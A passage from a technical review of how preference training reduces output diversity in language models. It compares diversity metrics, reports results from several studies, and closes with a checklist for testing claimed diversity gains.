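| Self-BLEU, sequences of up to two words (lower is more varied) | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Entropy over whole answers | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Groups of answers with the same meaning | 1 | 4 | 4 |
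| Different meanings among usable answers, divided by 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |

Distinct-1 ranks the noisy model first and the varied model last, while the measure with a quality threshold ranks all three models in the reverse order. Entropy does not distinguish the three models. The varied model scores poorly on wording because all its answers begin with "You could".

The same reversal occurs in real models. For stories, Karouzos and colleagues found that EAD rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

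### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

A model that tells the same ten jokes whatever the topic can look varied on any single prompt, but it lacks variety across prompts. Another model may lack variety within a prompt because it has only one joke per topic, even though the joke changes with the topic.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured diversity both within and across prompts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. For diversity within a prompt, they scored each set of 16 summaries and averaged the scores. For diversity across prompts, they scored a single set containing one summary of each post.

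RLHF produced much less variety within prompts than supervised fine-tuning, by both EAD and embedding distance. The difference across prompts was smaller, and the NLI measure showed no meaningful difference in either case. Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 answers from the supervised model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Its summaries were better than RLHF's and about as varied across prompts as the supervised model's, or more so. The reward model alone therefore doesn't explain RLHF's loss of variety across prompts.

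Two of their other results limit what we can conclude. They found no meaningful differences in diversity on general instructions, where answers are longer and RLHF lengthens them further. They suspected that their measures don't suit long texts. They also found that a stronger KL penalty reduced variety among answers to the same prompt. A larger $\beta$ should bring the target closer to the supervised model, whose answers were more varied, so this result suggests that the trained model didn't reach the target.

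### Where variety disappears during training

Karouzos and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through three lines of training. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct line used the same three stages with data from more sources. The RL-Zero line applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and removed the reasoning traces before measuring anything. The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's:

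| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed little variety from the Think models because earlier training had already removed most of it. In the Instruct line, DPO removed almost a quarter of the base model's variety. Measuring only the DPO stage could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about its effect, depending on the data used in earlier training.

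However, the two lines are not independent. Instruct training started from the Think model after its supervised stage, by which point 62% of the variety had been lost. The −38 therefore combines a 62-point loss with a 24-point recovery. Either the broader data or the retraining itself may have caused the recovery.

RL-Zero's 93% is also less impressive than it looks, because RL-Zero largely kept the base model's quality along with its variety. On grade-school mathematics, its models answered 50 to 61% of problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. On stories, they tied with the base model, while Think and Instruct won more than 97% of comparisons against it.

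Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. They concluded that variety did not recover on any task, but by their own figures it did for summaries. On Reddit posts, embedding distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The extra variety may have been worthless, since the win rate for news summaries fell by about half.

Part of any loss of diversity comes from wrong answers disappearing. Karouzos and colleagues separated this from real narrowing by comparing the distance among all answers with the distance among correct ones. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, less than 10% of the drop remained among correct answers. The share was 38% on MBPP, another programming benchmark, 57 to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow formatting instructions.

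Losing variety among correct answers also reduces the benefit of repeated sampling. Two of the models solved about 49% of algebra problems on the first attempt, but one had twice as much variety among its correct answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the more varied model's accuracy by 15 points and the other's by 7.

Removing errors can't explain all the narrowing on hard problems either. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different answers that models gave to questions they hadn't yet solved. Reinforcement learning reduced that number too, even though none of those answers were correct. Training on solvable questions had apparently narrowed the model's guesses on the others. The trained model eventually solved fewer of the training questions than the base model did with the same number of samples.

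### Models can vary too much

Each of these comparisons uses the base model as the standard, but the right amount of variety depends on what the model should imitate. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with people. It uses the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to a prompt match. For a human distribution $p$ and a model $q$, the measure is

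$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}.$$

A value above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than people do, and a value below 1 means that it varies too much. In the survey on income inequality, suppose 55% of respondents choose a higher minimum wage and 15% choose each of the other three policies. Two randomly chosen respondents then agree 37% of the time. A model that gives the majority answer 99% of the time has $R = 2.65$, and one that chooses each policy equally often has $R = 0.68$. But a model that chooses one of the minority policies 55% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time has $R = 1$, because $R$ depends on how much the answers vary and not on whether the model gives the right answers in the right proportions.

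Limited training data can push $R$ either way. If $b$ is the average difference between the trained model and the target over many training runs, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{\text{variance across runs} + \sum_a b(a)^2 + 2\sum_a p(a)\,b(a)}{\sum_a p(a)^2}.$$

The first two terms can only raise $R$. For example, if the target is an even split and half the runs learn 60–40 while the other half learn 40–60, the average matches the target but every run has $R = 1.04$. The last term is negative when the model still gives too little probability to the popular answers.

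The experiments used four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92 before fine-tuning. The fourth started closest to 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on every survey.

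On programming problems, the ratios before fine-tuning ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models too varied and both Gemma models too narrow. But the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be syntactically valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety could come from incorrect programs. The study covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that adding data can correct preference training.

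### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, give a simple picture of the trade-off. They sampled ten answers to each open-ended prompt from Llama-3-8B and from its instruction-tuned version:

| Model | Groups of different meaning, out of 10 answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.13 | 1.28 |
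| Instruction-tuned | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model was 3.15 times as diverse as the tuned one, and the tuned one had 5.95 times the quality, but both ratios can be misleading. The group count includes answers of any quality, so some of the 8.13 groups may be useless answers. Preferences also don't fix the absolute level of a reward, so we could add 10 to both quality averages and reduce the ratio from 5.95 to 1.56.

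Some conflict between quality and diversity is mathematically unavoidable whenever quality is a matter of degree. In the four-answer example, only a model that always writes ac gets the highest average reward. Now suppose that users care only whether an answer is acceptable, and that only ac and ad are. A model that writes each half the time has perfect quality and an entropy of 1 bit. This is less than the reference policy's 2 bits only because the model has stopped writing the bad answers.

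Shypula and colleagues make the strongest case that the trade-off depends on how it is measured. They scored pairs of stories by multiplying the difference between the two by the quality of each. Preference-tuned models scored lower than base models on unweighted difference (effect size −4.58) but higher on the quality-weighted score (effect size 1.53). The effect size is the difference in average scores divided by its standard deviation.

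The weighting strongly favours the higher-quality model, though, because it multiplies by quality twice. Suppose a base model's stories have quality 0.2 and differ by 0.9, while a tuned model's have quality 0.8 and differ by 0.3. The tuned model scores 0.192 and the base model 0.036, a ratio of about five. If quality counted only once, the scores would be 0.24 and 0.18, so the tuned model would still score higher, but only by a third.

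Shypula and colleagues also compared only the valid programs. Among these, the preference-tuned models' programs were less diverse than the supervised models', with an effect size of −1.31, and the drop was larger after reinforcement learning. The preference-tuned models still produced more useful variety per attempt because more of their programs worked.

Which figure matters depends on whether a user can filter the answers. Suppose 20% of a base model's programs work and every working program is different, while 90% of a tuned model's programs work but fall into only five types. In 32 attempts, the base model produces about six different working programs and the tuned model produces about five. In 320 attempts, the base model produces 64 and the tuned model still produces five. But the tuned model is clearly better for a user who reads only one or two answers.

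Current models may lose more variety than they need to, even if some trade-off is inevitable, as Kirk and colleagues suspected. Results from BACo, Wang and colleagues' method for switching between the base and tuned models during generation, support this. One version lets the base model choose the next token when its top choice has a low probability, which suggests that several continuations are plausible. The tuned model supplies function words and handles the positions where the base model is confident. A threshold controls the balance. Across 22 pairings of diversity and quality measures, the best version improved on the strongest competing generation method by 21.3% overall, and human ratings also showed an improvement.

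BACo requires two models at generation time, and the comparison leaves out models trained for diversity. The comparison still shows that a better balance of diversity and quality is possible than adjusting either model's temperature can achieve. Pan and colleagues' finding that QEMPO improved both diversity and quality supports this. The evidence suggests that the two do trade off at the frontier, but that the frontier lies some distance beyond where ordinary preference training stops.

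### How to judge a claimed gain

A fair test starts with deciding what should vary, such as ideas, solution methods or opinions, and what makes an answer usable. The rest of the procedure applies to any method said to increase diversity with little loss of quality.

1. Sweep the sampling temperature for every method, including the model before preference training. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their models at 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. Equal temperatures don't put models at equal quality.

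2. Plot diversity against quality and compare methods where one of the two is equal. If method A wins 50% of comparisons with three groups of meaning per prompt, and method B wins 45% with five, neither has won yet. Raising A's temperature until it also wins 45% settles the question at that level. Wang and colleagues summarise each method by the area under its curve, which is convenient, but a method can gain area at quality levels that nobody would accept.

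3. Control length in both measures. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared only the first 128 or 512 words of correct solutions. It also used only questions on which both models had at least two correct solutions of sufficient length, so that a weaker model wasn't represented by its easiest questions alone. Its measure covered wording and not the number of different solution methods. For quality, a judge that favours long answers needs a length correction.

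4. Use more than one judge, and keep the judge separate from the reward model used in training. Shypula and colleagues used the same model to score both the quality and the similarity of stories. If such a judge undervalues unusual writing, the error affects both parts of the result. People should check a sample, especially the answers that contribute most to the diversity score.

5. Calculate errors over prompts. Sixteen answers to each of 500 prompts make 8,000 texts but only 500 independent prompts. Compute the difference between two methods on each prompt, then divide the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of 500. A standard deviation of 0.1 in embedding distance gives a standard error of 0.0045. The error bars of Kirk and colleagues show the spread between posts, which is about 22 times larger than the standard error. Pan and colleagues report deviations over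 five runs, which don't show how results would change with other prompts. A full test needs several training runs as well.

6. Remove the token signal and the balance loss separately. This takes four training runs from the same model on the same data:

| | Ordinary KL-regularised loss | Balance loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the whole answer | Baseline | Shows the effect of the balance loss |
| Token rewards | Shows the effect of the token signal | Full method |

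All four runs should use the same target distribution. If token rewards with the ordinary loss perform as well as the full method, the GFlowNet part adds nothing. If neither change helps alone but the two help together, the gain comes from combining them. The published tests of GDPO and LLMdoctor don't include all four runs.
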